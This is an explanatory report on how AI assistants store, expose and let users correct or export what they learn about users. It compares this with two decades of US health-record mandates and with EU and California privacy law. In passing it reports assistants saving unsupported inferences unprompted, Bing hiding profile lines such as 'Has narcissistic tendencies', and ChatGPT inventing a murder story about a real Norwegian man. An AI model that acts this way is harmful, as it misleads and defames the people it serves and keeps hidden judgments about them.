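# Making an AI assistant's model of its user portable, inspectable and correctable

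## What an assistant learns about its user and where it is kept

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around a language model, a system that produces replies after training on very large amounts of text. Early assistants kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so people had to explain their diet or job again in each new conversation. Since 2024 their makers have added features, usually called "memory", that carry information about a person between conversations. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, checked the help pages of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in September 2026 and found such a feature in the free version of all five.

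An assistant's *user model* is everything it holds or infers about a user that changes how it answers that user. The effect on answers can be large. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, compares two replies to a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash control under water. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the diver to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it named a trigger that fits the diver's camera housing.

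A user model can also be wrong. For example, a user who avoids gluten asks for a bakery that makes a good sponge cake, because a friend loves it, and the assistant concludes that the user now eats gluten. Once stored, that conclusion affects later recommendations, and the user may not know it exists. This example is adapted from Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an essay from the law firm ZwillGen.

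### Five places where a user model can sit

The simplest place to keep what an assistant learns is a list of *saved memories*, short notes about the user that the assistant stores and rereads in later chats. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, published the instructions behind the first version of ChatGPT's saved memories. OpenAI had given the model a tool named "bio" and told it to send anything worth keeping to that tool. The text would then reappear in future conversations.

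Suppose the user asks how to thicken a stew and mentions that gluten makes them ill. The model replies about cornflour and also sends the tool the note "User avoids gluten." The application around the model, which is ordinary software, saves that note under the user's account. Three weeks later the user opens a new chat and asks what to cook for dinner. The application puts the note and the question together in the *context window*, the text that the model processes when it answers, and the model suggests a risotto. If the sponge-cake request has meanwhile produced a second note, "User now eats gluten", the model may suggest pasta instead.

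A model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training, are the same for all users, and Loomba and Leong write that a system almost never learns from a user's chats by changing them. However, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the company may use personal-account chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left a setting on. Such training changes a later model for everyone and is a poor way to store information about one person.

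However, notes become outdated. A sentence about a trip next July is false by August. OpenAI addresses this with a *memory summary*, a running text about the user that its system rewrites from past chats. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, moved away from such a summary in the same year. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the older Claude memory was a synthesis renewed every 24 hours, while the current one is a set of separate topics that Claude saves during the chat. A user can delete the gluten error from a list as a single item, but in a summary it may be half a sentence about the user's cooking, and the next rewrite could bring it back from the old conversation.

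*Chat-history retrieval* leaves old conversations as they are and searches them when a new question arrives, placing the matching passages before the model as it answers. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* has a simple case: a user once said they like Thai food, and ChatGPT may take that into account when they later ask what to have for lunch. The remark and the question need not share a single important word, so a keyword search could miss the link. Many systems therefore use *embeddings*. A separate model converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, in such a way that passages with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A common measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity,

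cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way and lies near 0 when they have little in common. The software compares the new question with the stored passages and hands the model the few that score highest. Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation, and Anthropic uses it for Claude's searches of past chats. The score mostly reflects topic. The stew conversation and the sponge-cake conversation are both about food, so either may turn up when the user asks about dinner, and the score gives little sign that the cake was for somebody else.

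A user model can also be stored as numbers instead of sentences. A developer can train a small set of extra weights on one person's conversations, or fit a *preference vector*, a list of numbers that pushes the model's output towards what that person has liked before. Such a system might suggest rice more often, but it would contain no line reading "avoids gluten". Morris (2025) argues for putting private knowledge into weights in *Stuffing Context Is Not Memory, Updating Weights Is*, and Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, a start-up that wants to do this with a team's knowledge. Engram aims to build a model with a company's knowledge, which differs from tuning a model to one consumer.

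Finally, a model makes new inferences about its user in every conversation. As it processes the text, the numbers passing through its layers come to reflect guesses about the writer, such as their age or expertise, or whether the cake is for them. These guesses affect the reply even if they never appear in it. Together with whatever is stored in weights tuned to the user, they form the *latent user model*, the part that the system does not write down. Researchers can read some of this activity using access to the model's internals that ordinary users do not have. Switching memory off does not prevent these guesses, because the model can still make them from the current conversation. Google tells Gemini users that if they turn personalization off in the middle of a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier part as context.

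Today's consumer assistants rely mainly on stored text and searches, to which they add fresh inferences. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories or a summary, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Claude combines its saved topics with a search of old chats for paying users. OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention model weights tuned to individual users in their help pages.

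### Stated, observed and inferred

*Provided data* are what the user told the service, such as "gluten makes me ill" or an entry typed into the settings, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes. *Observed data* are the service's records of the user's behaviour. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature, which Google offered to adult subscribers in the United States in early 2026, can draw on a user's Search and YouTube history, so searches for gluten-free bakeries could reveal a diet the user never mentioned in a chat. *Inferred data* are what the service concluded from the other two. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* states that Gemini Enterprise, the version for companies, "infers stylistic preferences and location".

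Inferences are also what people object to most. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the early memory feature in Microsoft's Bing. The team had meant to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid them after people reacted badly to lines such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Presumably the inferences kept shaping answers after that, and nobody outside the team could dispute them.

The best evidence on what the notes contain comes from people who donated their own ChatGPT data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,050 notes from 65 people back to the messages that triggered them. Most of the study's participants were from Europe or the United States. Only 4% of the notes followed a message containing a word such as "remember" or "save"; the system started the rest by itself. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) ran a similar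 check, with some allowance for misspelt commands, on 7,051 notes from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 4.6%. Both studies cover the older list of saved memories, not the newer summary.

Of the notes that Dash and colleagues examined, 52% described the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a preference. One recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. They found that 28% of the notes held personal data as European law defines it, and 7% fell into the law's specially protected categories, chiefly health. The 28% and 7% figures are approximate because a language model did this classification and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. A note about gluten may well count as health information, which providers treat differently. Anthropic has Claude leave health topics out of memory unless the user opts in.

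Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each note with the user's history to check whether the note went beyond what the user said. It rated 77% of notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings are undeserved, because the judging model had no access to files that users had uploaded. Others repeat the gluten mistake. For example, one participant asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana," although the request might have been for a friend's birthday.

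These ratings measure whether a note follows from the conversation, and a note can do so without being true of the person. Zaman and Hoque found temporary complaints stored as lasting traits, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". Dash and colleagues suggest that old notes influence new ones, so one error may lead to others. In their data, the wording of notes overlapped much more with the user's whole history, including earlier notes, than with the triggering message alone (84% against 47%). Some of that gap arises because a longer text offers more words to match.

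A reader of the list would benefit from *provenance*, a record of where and when each entry originated and whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. Without this record, "User avoids gluten" and "User now eats gluten" look equally well founded, and the later note looks like an update.

### Three separate tests

A user model is *inspectable* if the user, or an auditor acting for the user, can read everything in it that affects the assistant's answers. It is *correctable* if editing an entry changes later answers and the old entry does not return. It is *portable* if the user can export it and another assistant can load it and answer accordingly. Each test applies separately to each place where the model is kept, and passing in one place is little evidence of passing in another.

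| Where the user model sits | Inspectable | Correctable | Portable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories in Claude | Yes, topic by topic | Yes, by editing or deleting a topic | Partly: the export includes them, but the next assistant may not use them all |
| Saved memories in ChatGPT (older list) | Yes | Yes, though the original chat remains | By copying; missing from the data export |
| Memory summary in ChatGPT | Partly: it omits details | Partly: it accepts corrections, but the source chats remain | By copying what is visible |
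| Chat-history retrieval in ChatGPT | Partly: the chats are readable, their influence on a reply only sometimes | Crudely: by deleting a chat or marking it as not relevant | The chats are; the search system stays behind |
| Weights or vectors tuned to one user | No | Only by retraining or resetting | Rarely: they fit the model they came from |
| Inferences in internal activity | Not by the user | Only by objecting within the chat | No |

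The two rows on saved memories show that whether users can export them depends on the provider's choices as well as the technology. Short written notes are easy to export, and Anthropic includes them in its data exports, but Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, ChatGPT's export no longer contained them in September 2026. By contrast, users can download years of old chats but cannot edit them, for example to add "for my friend" to the sentence about sponge cake.

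Correction is harder than it looks from any single settings page because the same fact is often stored in several places. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. If a fact came from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that mentions it and then disconnect the app. If they do only one, Gemini may find the fact again.

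### Lock-in and misaligned personalization

The more detailed an assistant's user model, the harder the assistant is to leave. *Lock-in* is a user's dependence on one provider because leaving would be more trouble than staying. "The better it knows you, the less you want to switch," writes Vonk, who slightly overstates the problem by adding that none of the setup comes along. Google's *Make the switch* and Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* both describe a way to transfer some of it. The user pastes a ready-made request into the old assistant, which writes out what it has on them, and then pastes the result into the new one. But Anthropic calls its import experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. A note about gluten could be lost this way, and the user might not notice until mealtime.

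*Misaligned personalization* means adapting to a user in ways that work against the user's interests or considered wishes. A false entry can cause it, as when the assistant sends a person who cannot eat gluten to a wheat bakery. An accurate user model can also cause it. Dash and colleagues point to the risk that an assistant that keeps fitting its answers to a user's stated beliefs will close the user off from other views. Correcting entries would not help in this case, because the problem is how the system uses accurate ones. The user would have to change how the assistant adapts, or leave, and lock-in makes leaving difficult.

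Health records are the closest precedent for an assistant's model of its user, because other people write them about a patient, they are hard to move, and they do harm when they are wrong. American lawmakers and regulators have spent about two decades trying to make them readable, correctable and transferable.

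## What two decades of health-data mandates achieved

American rules on health data have pursued three outcomes that people often confuse. A record is digital when a computer stores it, available when the patient or another clinic can get a copy, and usable elsewhere when the system that receives the copy can act on it. Suppose a hospital diagnoses a patient with coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, and the patient can download the record. The record is digital and available, but it is usable elsewhere only if a second hospital can load it and the kitchen there leaves bread off the patient's tray without anyone retyping the diagnosis.

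### A right to a copy

Patients have had a right to see and copy their records since 2003 under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule binds health insurers and nearly all hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. A provider has 30 days to answer a request and may extend the deadline once by another 30.

In 2003 the copy was usually on paper, because the rule did not require anyone to keep records electronically. The right also depends on a provider willing to answer. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) describes a patient who asked the eye-care company Azul Vision for records on January 9, 2023, complained to the government that April and received them on January 6, 2025. The company paid $50,000 in a settlement that the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, announced in August 2026. It was the office's 55th settlement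 over patient access. The number of settlements is a poor measure of how many providers comply, because it depends on which complaints the office pursues.

### Paying for electronic records

In 2009 Congress used the HITECH Act, part of that year's economic stimulus, to offer hospitals and doctors extra payments through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. To qualify, they had to use record software that had passed a federal certification test. The payments began in 2011 and came to more than 30 billion dollars. From 2015 Medicare cut its rates for those who had not complied.

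Hospitals and physicians adopted electronic records quickly. In *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements*, Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026) report that the share of hospitals with an electronic record system rose from 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 99% in 2024. The share of physicians with one rose from 17% to 91% between 2008 and 2024. The 2008 figures use an older definition because they predate the federal certification program, but a change of definition could not account for a rise this large.

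To test whether hospitals would have adopted electronic records without the subsidy, Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared eligible hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. After the program began, adoption rose by about 14 percentage points a year in eligible hospitals and about 3 in the others. The two groups differ in other ways, but the gap in growth rates had been much smaller before the program, so the subsidy probably explains a good part of the growth.

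### View, download, transmit

HITECH paid only for "meaningful use" of the software, because a hospital could otherwise have bought it and barely used it. The health department defined meaningful use in stages. Stage 1, from 2011, mostly required recording information in a structured form. Stage 2, from 2014, also required letting patients view their records online, download them and send them to someone else. Doctors had to offer this access to more than half of their patients, and more than 5% of their patients had to use it.

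Doctors objected to the 5% requirement, saying they could not control what their patients did, and in 2015 the department reduced it to a single patient for that year and the next. Regulators can check that a download button exists much more easily than they can hold a provider responsible for whether anyone presses it. Regulators writing a rule on exporting an assistant's user model would also have to choose between requiring the feature and requiring that people use it.

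Large numbers of patients came to use their records online, but this took a decade. *Individuals’ Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine, 2025) reports a national survey of 7,278 people. In 2014, 42% said a provider or insurer had offered them online access, and 25% had used it in the past year. By 2024, the figures were 77% and 65%. Only 27% of the people approached took part, and the results are weighted to allow for this.

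The steepest rise in use, from 38% to 57%, came between 2020 and 2022, when the pandemic was pushing patients online and new federal rules were taking effect. Richwine names both as possible causes, but their effects can't be separated using the survey. Encouragement from a doctor or nurse may also matter. Among people offered access, 87% of those whose provider encouraged them to use it did so, compared with 57% of the others. Some of that difference could arise because providers encourage the patients who need their records most.

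Gabriel, Richwine and colleagues (2025), in *Growth of Health IT-Enabled Patient Engagement Capabilities Among U.S. Hospitals*, found that 99% of hospitals let patients view their information in 2024, 96% let them download it and 84% let them transmit it. Only 56% let patients import records from another organization into the hospital's portal, so a patient can often download a record from one portal but not add it to the next. Federal programs had long rewarded the first three functions but never importing. Gabriel and colleagues list the missing incentive as one possible reason for the gap, along with technical difficulty and low demand.

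### Whether the subsidies tied hospitals to their vendors

HITECH plausibly made hospitals more dependent on record-software vendors. The payments had deadlines, so hospitals had to choose quickly among certified products. Certification at first focused on what a product could do for the hospital using it, and gave little attention to how that hospital could move all its data to another product. After installing a system, a hospital trains its staff on it, builds templates and connects its laboratory machines. Changing vendor means paying for most of this again, without a subsidy. A vendor with many customers can also make it particularly easy for them to exchange records, which gives a hospital a reason to buy the system its neighbours use.

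Some evidence suggests that what a hospital can offer its patients depends on its software vendor. In 2024, 92% of hospitals that used the market leader's software let patients access their records through apps, compared with 70% of hospitals that used other vendors, according to Gabriel and colleagues. However, this comparison does not adjust for hospital size, and large hospitals offer app access more often than small ones (94% compared with 76%). Patel and colleagues found that the share of hospitals sending records over a network run by their vendor rose from 43% in 2018 to 62% in 2025.

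Other figures suggest the opposite. The share of hospitals that send records over national networks, which connect customers of different vendors, rose faster in the same period, from 35% to 75%. Patel and colleagues also asked hospitals about seven obstacles to exchange, including the difficulty of exchanging records across vendors' platforms. Fewer hospitals called each one a major barrier in 2025 than in 2023, although most still considered each at least a minor barrier. Olsen (July 2026) reported in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* that fewer companies may be obstructing the flow of records, though some may do so often.

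Records now move between different vendors' systems more easily than they did. But a hospital can exchange records every day with a system it could not afford to switch to, so hospitals may still be more tied to their vendors than before. None of these surveys measured the cost of switching, and the claim that subsidies raised it is plausible but unproven.

### Apps of the patient's choice

By the mid-2010s, many patients had a separate login for each clinic and no way to combine their records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibited both software makers and hospitals from information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with accessing or exchanging electronic health information. It also required makers of certified software to open their systems to other programs.

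The details came in a 2020 rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), the part of the health department that oversees record software. Makers of certified software had to provide a standard application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data from another, using a common format called FHIR. A patient could then pick an app, log in to the hospital through it and have it fetch their record for free. Makers also had to build a function to export everything the system held electronically about a patient.

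By 2024, 81% of hospitals offered patients access through apps, and 70% offered it through FHIR, the common standard. The difference matters most among for-profit hospitals, where Gabriel and colleagues found that 81% offered app access but only 26% offered it through FHIR. An app written for FHIR would not work at most for-profit hospitals, even though most of them offer access through an app.

Among people who looked at their records online, the share who used an app also grew, from 38% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, or about 37% of all adults. But this includes use of the hospital's or vendor's own app, and Richwine cites earlier work showing that patients overwhelmingly use such apps. A closer measure of the 2020 rule's aim is the share of people who used an independent app to combine records from several places, which rose from 2% in 2022 to 7% in 2024. In 2024, 59% of people had more than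 one online record. Richwine leaves open whether people don't know about these apps or don't want them. Either explanation could also apply to AI assistants, and each calls for a different remedy.

The full exports also appear to be hard for patients and doctors to read. In February 2026 the health department, HHS, announced a prize competition for tools that would turn a patient's exported record into "clear, usable information". Two months earlier ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. It argued that many were redundant, outdated or already met by the market, and that the changes would save software makers about $1.5 billion.

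### A national network

Apps help only patients who think to use them, and an emergency room doctor needs to get a patient's record without the patient's help. For years, access depended on whether the doctor's hospital belonged to the same regional or vendor network as the hospital holding the record. The Cures Act had called for a framework to connect these networks. ONC published it in January 2022 as the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), and exchange under it began in December 2023.

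TEFCA is a network of networks. The Sequoia Project, the non-profit that coordinates TEFCA for ONC, describes the structure in its briefing *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026). Eleven approved networks connect directly to one another, and each hospital or clinic joins through one of them and accepts the same terms. When a doctor searches for a patient's earlier records, the request goes from the clinic to its network, then to the other networks and on to the organizations that may hold records. Each request carries a code for its purpose, such as treatment or public health. The recipient must reply to requests for some purposes but may choose whom to answer for others.

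Document exchange through TEFCA has grown very quickly. Members exchanged 10 million documents in 2024, 464 million in 2025 and 415 million in the first three months of 2026, according to The Sequoia Project (2026). The total passed 2 billion by late 2026, as The Sequoia Project's *Advancing Nationwide Interoperability of Electronic Health Information with TEFCA* shows. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of War joined in November. In June, HHS stated that the total had grown from 10 million to more than a billion in less than one year, but its February announcement dated the 10 million to January 2025, so the growth took more than a year.

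Membership in TEFCA is voluntary and incomplete. Patel and colleagues found that 43% of hospitals took part in 2025 and another 37% planned to. Among health information organizations, many of which ran regional exchanges long before TEFCA, only 22% had joined and 24% were unsure whether they would, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* (2026).

Patients can also send requests through TEFCA, using an approved app, and members must reply, but many have not done so reliably. The Sequoia Project's *TEFCA Individual Access Services (IAS) Exchange Purpose Changes Under Consideration* (2026) called the response to these requests "suboptimal" and attributed it to technical differences and unclear policy. Much of the difficulty is in matching people to records. A hospital that receives a request from someone who has never logged in to its portal must decide whether this is the patient it treated,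 and a wrong match discloses a stranger's medical history. The February 2026 proposal would have required a reply whenever seven verified details matched, including name, birth date and address, with some allowance for nicknames and old addresses. The rules in force since August require the app to include an email address or mobile number in the request and to check that the reply concerns the right person.

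### Records that arrive and records that doctors use

The number of documents exchanged does not show whether anyone opened them. A yearly survey by the American Hospital Association comes somewhat closer to measuring that. The figures below are from ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) and cover nonfederal American hospitals.

| Share of hospitals that | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
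|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send patient summaries electronically | 78% | 89% | 92% | 96% |
| Receive them electronically | 56% | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Search for outside records | 48% | 65% | 84% | 94% |
| Integrate what they receive into their own system | 40% | 62% | 78% | 79% |
| Do all four | 23% | 46% | 70% | 76% |

To "integrate" a summary means the hospital's software takes it in without manual entry. This share was also 79% in 2022, while the other three have kept rising since. At about one hospital in five, the coeliac diagnosis may therefore arrive but stay in a separate file until somebody retypes it.

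Outside patient information is also available much more often than it is used. *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals* (Gabriel, Richwine and colleagues, 2024) found that 71% of hospitals routinely had the outside information they needed in 2023, but only 42% reported that their clinicians often used it. These answers usually come from a hospital's head of information technology, who may not know how clinicians use the information. Family physicians were less positive. In a 2024 survey that Patel and colleagues summarize, only 13% often had outside medication lists that arrived automatically and were easy to find and to reconcile with their own.

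In 2025, 73% of hospitals still sent some records by mail or fax, slightly more than in 2018. The gains are also uneven. In 2023, 53% of hospitals in a larger system routinely did all four things in the table, compared with 22% of independent hospitals.

### The European timetable

The European Union has put most of these elements into a single law, the European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025. Most of its provisions apply later. From March 2029, patients and doctors across the Union should be able to use a first group of records, including patient summaries and prescriptions. Medical images, laboratory results and hospital discharge reports follow in March 2031. Before selling a record system, its maker must build in a component that reads and writes a common European format. Patients get free online access and may add information, which the system must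 mark as coming from them.

The United States spent about a decade getting records onto computers before it required a standard interface. The European law sets the common format from the start, in countries where many records are already electronic. It is too early to know whether the European approach works better.

### Where the comparison with assistants is weak

Because Medicare provides a large share of most hospitals' income, American officials could pay hospitals to adopt electronic records and later cut the rates of those that refused. No public insurer pays for ChatGPT or Claude, so a regulator would have to rely mainly on orders and fines. The closest match among the American mandates is therefore HIPAA's right to a copy of one's records. Enforcing that right can be slow. In the Azul Vision case, more than three years passed between the patient's complaint and the settlement.

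Health records are also the work of licensed professionals. A doctor who enters a diagnosis signs it, has a duty to keep the record accurate and can usually explain the entry later. ChatGPT wrote, without being asked, most of the notes that Dash and colleagues traced. A note such as "User now eats gluten" has no human author who can explain it.

Medicine had a shared vocabulary long before these laws. Coeliac disease has a code in the International Classification of Diseases, and a hospital in another state will read it the same way. An AI assistant's note that "user avoids gluten" could refer to a disease, a diet or a dislike, and a second assistant would have to guess which. Even with decades of shared codes, about a fifth of hospitals still do not integrate the summaries they receive, so transfers between assistants, which have no such codes, will probably be harder.

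TEFCA's members struggle to establish who a patient is. Identifying the user should be easier when someone changes assistants, because that person can log in to both accounts.

Finally, clinicians write records for other people to read, so American lawmakers could assume there was a text to copy, and they argued over who should get it and in what form. An assistant's saved memories and summaries are also texts that can be copied, but its latent user model is not written down, so a right to a copy of it does little for the user.

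## What users can demand by law today

HIPAA does not cover a note about gluten in somebody's ChatGPT account, but general privacy law does. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people separate rights to see their personal data, have errors corrected and move the data to another service. Inferences generally fall under the rights to see and correct data, but not the right to move it.

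### Access

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a user demand a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who receives them and how long it expects to keep them. It has a month to answer and can take two more for complex requests.

Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. This plainly includes what the user typed and what the service recorded. Whether it includes the company's own conclusions about the user is less obvious, and the EU Court of Justice has ruled on that question several times.

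In *YS and Others* (2014), people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the memos in which officials had assessed their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the law gives people access to their data so they can check its accuracy, and an applicant cannot check a legal argument in that way.

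*Nowak* (2017) went further in the individual's favour. A trainee accountant in Ireland had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. Opinions and assessments count as well as facts if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. "User now eats gluten" meets all three criteria because it describes the user, the assistant keeps it to tailor replies, and it changes what the user is told to eat. *Nowak* did not overrule *YS*, but a note about someone's diet is much closer to an examiner's comment than to a legal argument, and the user can check it at once. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, also lists the results of personalization among the data covered by the right of access.

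In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

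This right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a dinner suggestion will rarely have. The user can therefore demand the note about gluten, but usually not an explanation of how the assistant used it.

The right of access is much less useful for the latent user model. The activity inside a model during one reply is normally gone by the time the user requests it. Weights tuned to one user would still exist, and a regulator might well treat them as personal data, but a copy would be a list of numbers that the user could not read.

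### Correction

Article 16 requires companies to correct wrong personal data without undue delay, which the law calls *rectification*. It also lets people complete a partial record by adding a statement of their own. While the company checks a disputed entry, the user can ask it to stop using that entry.

Whether data are accurate depends on what they are for. The Court noted in *Nowak* that an exam candidate cannot use rectification to correct wrong answers, because the script accurately records what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, the request for a sponge-cake bakery stays in the chat log because the user did make it, but the user should be able to have the false note that the assistant drew from it changed.

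Judgments of character are harder to dispute. If Bing's users had seen the hidden line "Has narcissistic tendencies" and objected, Microsoft could have replied that the line correctly recorded what the system had concluded. The Court has not settled how a person can refute such an opinion, and the person may only be able to add a statement.

Complaints against the makers of assistants have mostly concerned false statements that assistants make about people because of their training, rather than errors in an assistant's model of its user. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. One condition for lifting the order was that OpenAI let people have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy that April with a procedure for erasure, and told the Garante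 that it could not yet correct inaccuracies. The Garante fined the company €15 million in December 2024, mainly over transparency, age checks and the legal basis for training. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, according to press reports.

The Austrian campaign group noyb has brought two complaints about accuracy. It filed the first in April 2024 because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date, and that blocking it would also block other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed the second for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating it once it could search the web, but noyb argued that the falsehood might remain inside the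 model. Neither complaint appears to have led to a final ruling.

OpenAI's defence would not work for saved memories, because a provider can change a sentence in a database. Loomba and Leong point out that what the application saves may look like an ordinary database of personal information, with the usual duties of access, correction and deletion. The duty to correct a user model is therefore clearer than the duty to correct what a model has learned about the public, although regulators do not seem to have enforced it against an assistant's memory yet.

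### Portability

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive their data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format and to pass them to another company. They can also have the first company send the data directly to the other where technically feasible. The right applies when a company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, as most providers of consumer assistants do.

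The right to data portability covers only data that the person "provided". In guidelines revised in 2017, European regulators interpreted this to include what people enter and what a service observes as they use it, such as their search history. They excluded what the company infers or derives from those data, such as the results of personalization.

This line is hard to draw for saved memories. In "User avoids gluten", the user provided the fact, but the assistant chose the words. If regulators go by who supplied the fact, most notes are portable, but a provider could still leave out those that were inferred or poorly supported, which made up about a quarter of the notes that Dash and colleagues examined. If regulators go by who wrote the note, the provider could leave out nearly all of them. The original chats would be portable either way.

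*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) notes that a request to move data under Article 20 does not automatically erase the original. A user who also wants the old assistant's copy deleted has to make a separate request under Article 17.

### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is more explicit about inferences than the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to profile someone's preferences, attitudes and other characteristics.

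In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in an opinion that people can demand to see inferences a business generates internally if the business drew them from the kinds of information listed in the act and used them to create a profile. This applies whether the underlying information came from the consumer, a data broker or a public record. The business can keep its algorithm secret, but it has to justify withholding an inference as a trade secret. Courts give such opinions weight but are not bound by them.

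Californians have also had a right to correct their personal information since January 2023. When deciding whether to correct an entry, a business may consider the circumstances, including where the information came from. It may also delete a disputed entry instead of correcting it if this does not harm the consumer. For a user who avoids gluten, it could delete the mistaken entry "User now eats gluten", but not every note about gluten, because the assistant might then suggest pasta. If a business refuses to correct health information, the consumer can add a statement of up to 250 words for each disputed item.

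A 2024 amendment to California's privacy law added that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. This gives Californians a better argument than Europeans have that the law covers weights tuned to a user, though it is still doubtful that it covers a guess about the user that never appears in any output.

The CCPA is weaker on data portability. It requires a machine-readable format, where feasible, only for information "obtained from the consumer". A business must disclose its inferences about a consumer on request, but it can argue that it need not supply them in a form another service could load.

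### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes beyond the GDPR on data transfer. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must let users take their data for free, or let another company fetch the data with the user's permission, and it must provide "continuous and real-time access". A user of two assistants could then make each new chat in one available to the other.

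In *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, Bendinelli (2025) hopes that this would stop assistants from becoming closed systems, and argues that memories should be easy to move because they are essentially plain text. The law may not cover all memories, however. In draft guidelines of October 2025, the European Commission and EDPB (2025) include data that users provide, data that the gatekeeper observes and things that users create or request, such as a saved playlist, but exclude derived and inferred data. A memory that the user told the assistant to save resembles a playlist, but few memories are saved that way. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final guidelines in the last quarter of that year.

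The European Commission had not designated any standalone AI assistant under the DMA by September 2026. A Commission report lists seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. According to ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, an AI service can come under the DMA only if it fits one of the law's existing categories, such as search engines or virtual assistants. The Commission's *DMA Review*, completed in 2026, proposed no change to the law, but the Commission said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. The DMA already covers AI features that are integral to a designated service.

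ChatGPT's size is unlikely to prevent its designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA. The thresholds are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function alone. Crofts (2026), in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation*, reported in June that large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants.

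The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is now subject to risk assessments and independent audits, but the designation did not give its users the right in Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act.

### Other laws and proposals

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people the right to access data from connected products. It covers virtual assistants when they interact with these products, so a person who controls a smart oven by voice could obtain records of what they baked. The right again excludes inferred data. The act also makes it easier to switch between cloud services, but it is unclear whether those rules apply to a consumer chatbot.

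In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus". One change would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might try to use this rule against someone who wants a copy of their user model to switch assistants. The change takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

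Britain kept the GDPR's rights when it left the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that a company answering an access request need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. It also lets ministers create "smart data" schemes modelled on open banking, in which customers can have their bank share account data with other firms. Ministers could in principle set up such a scheme for assistants, but their plans have centred on sectors such as finance and energy.

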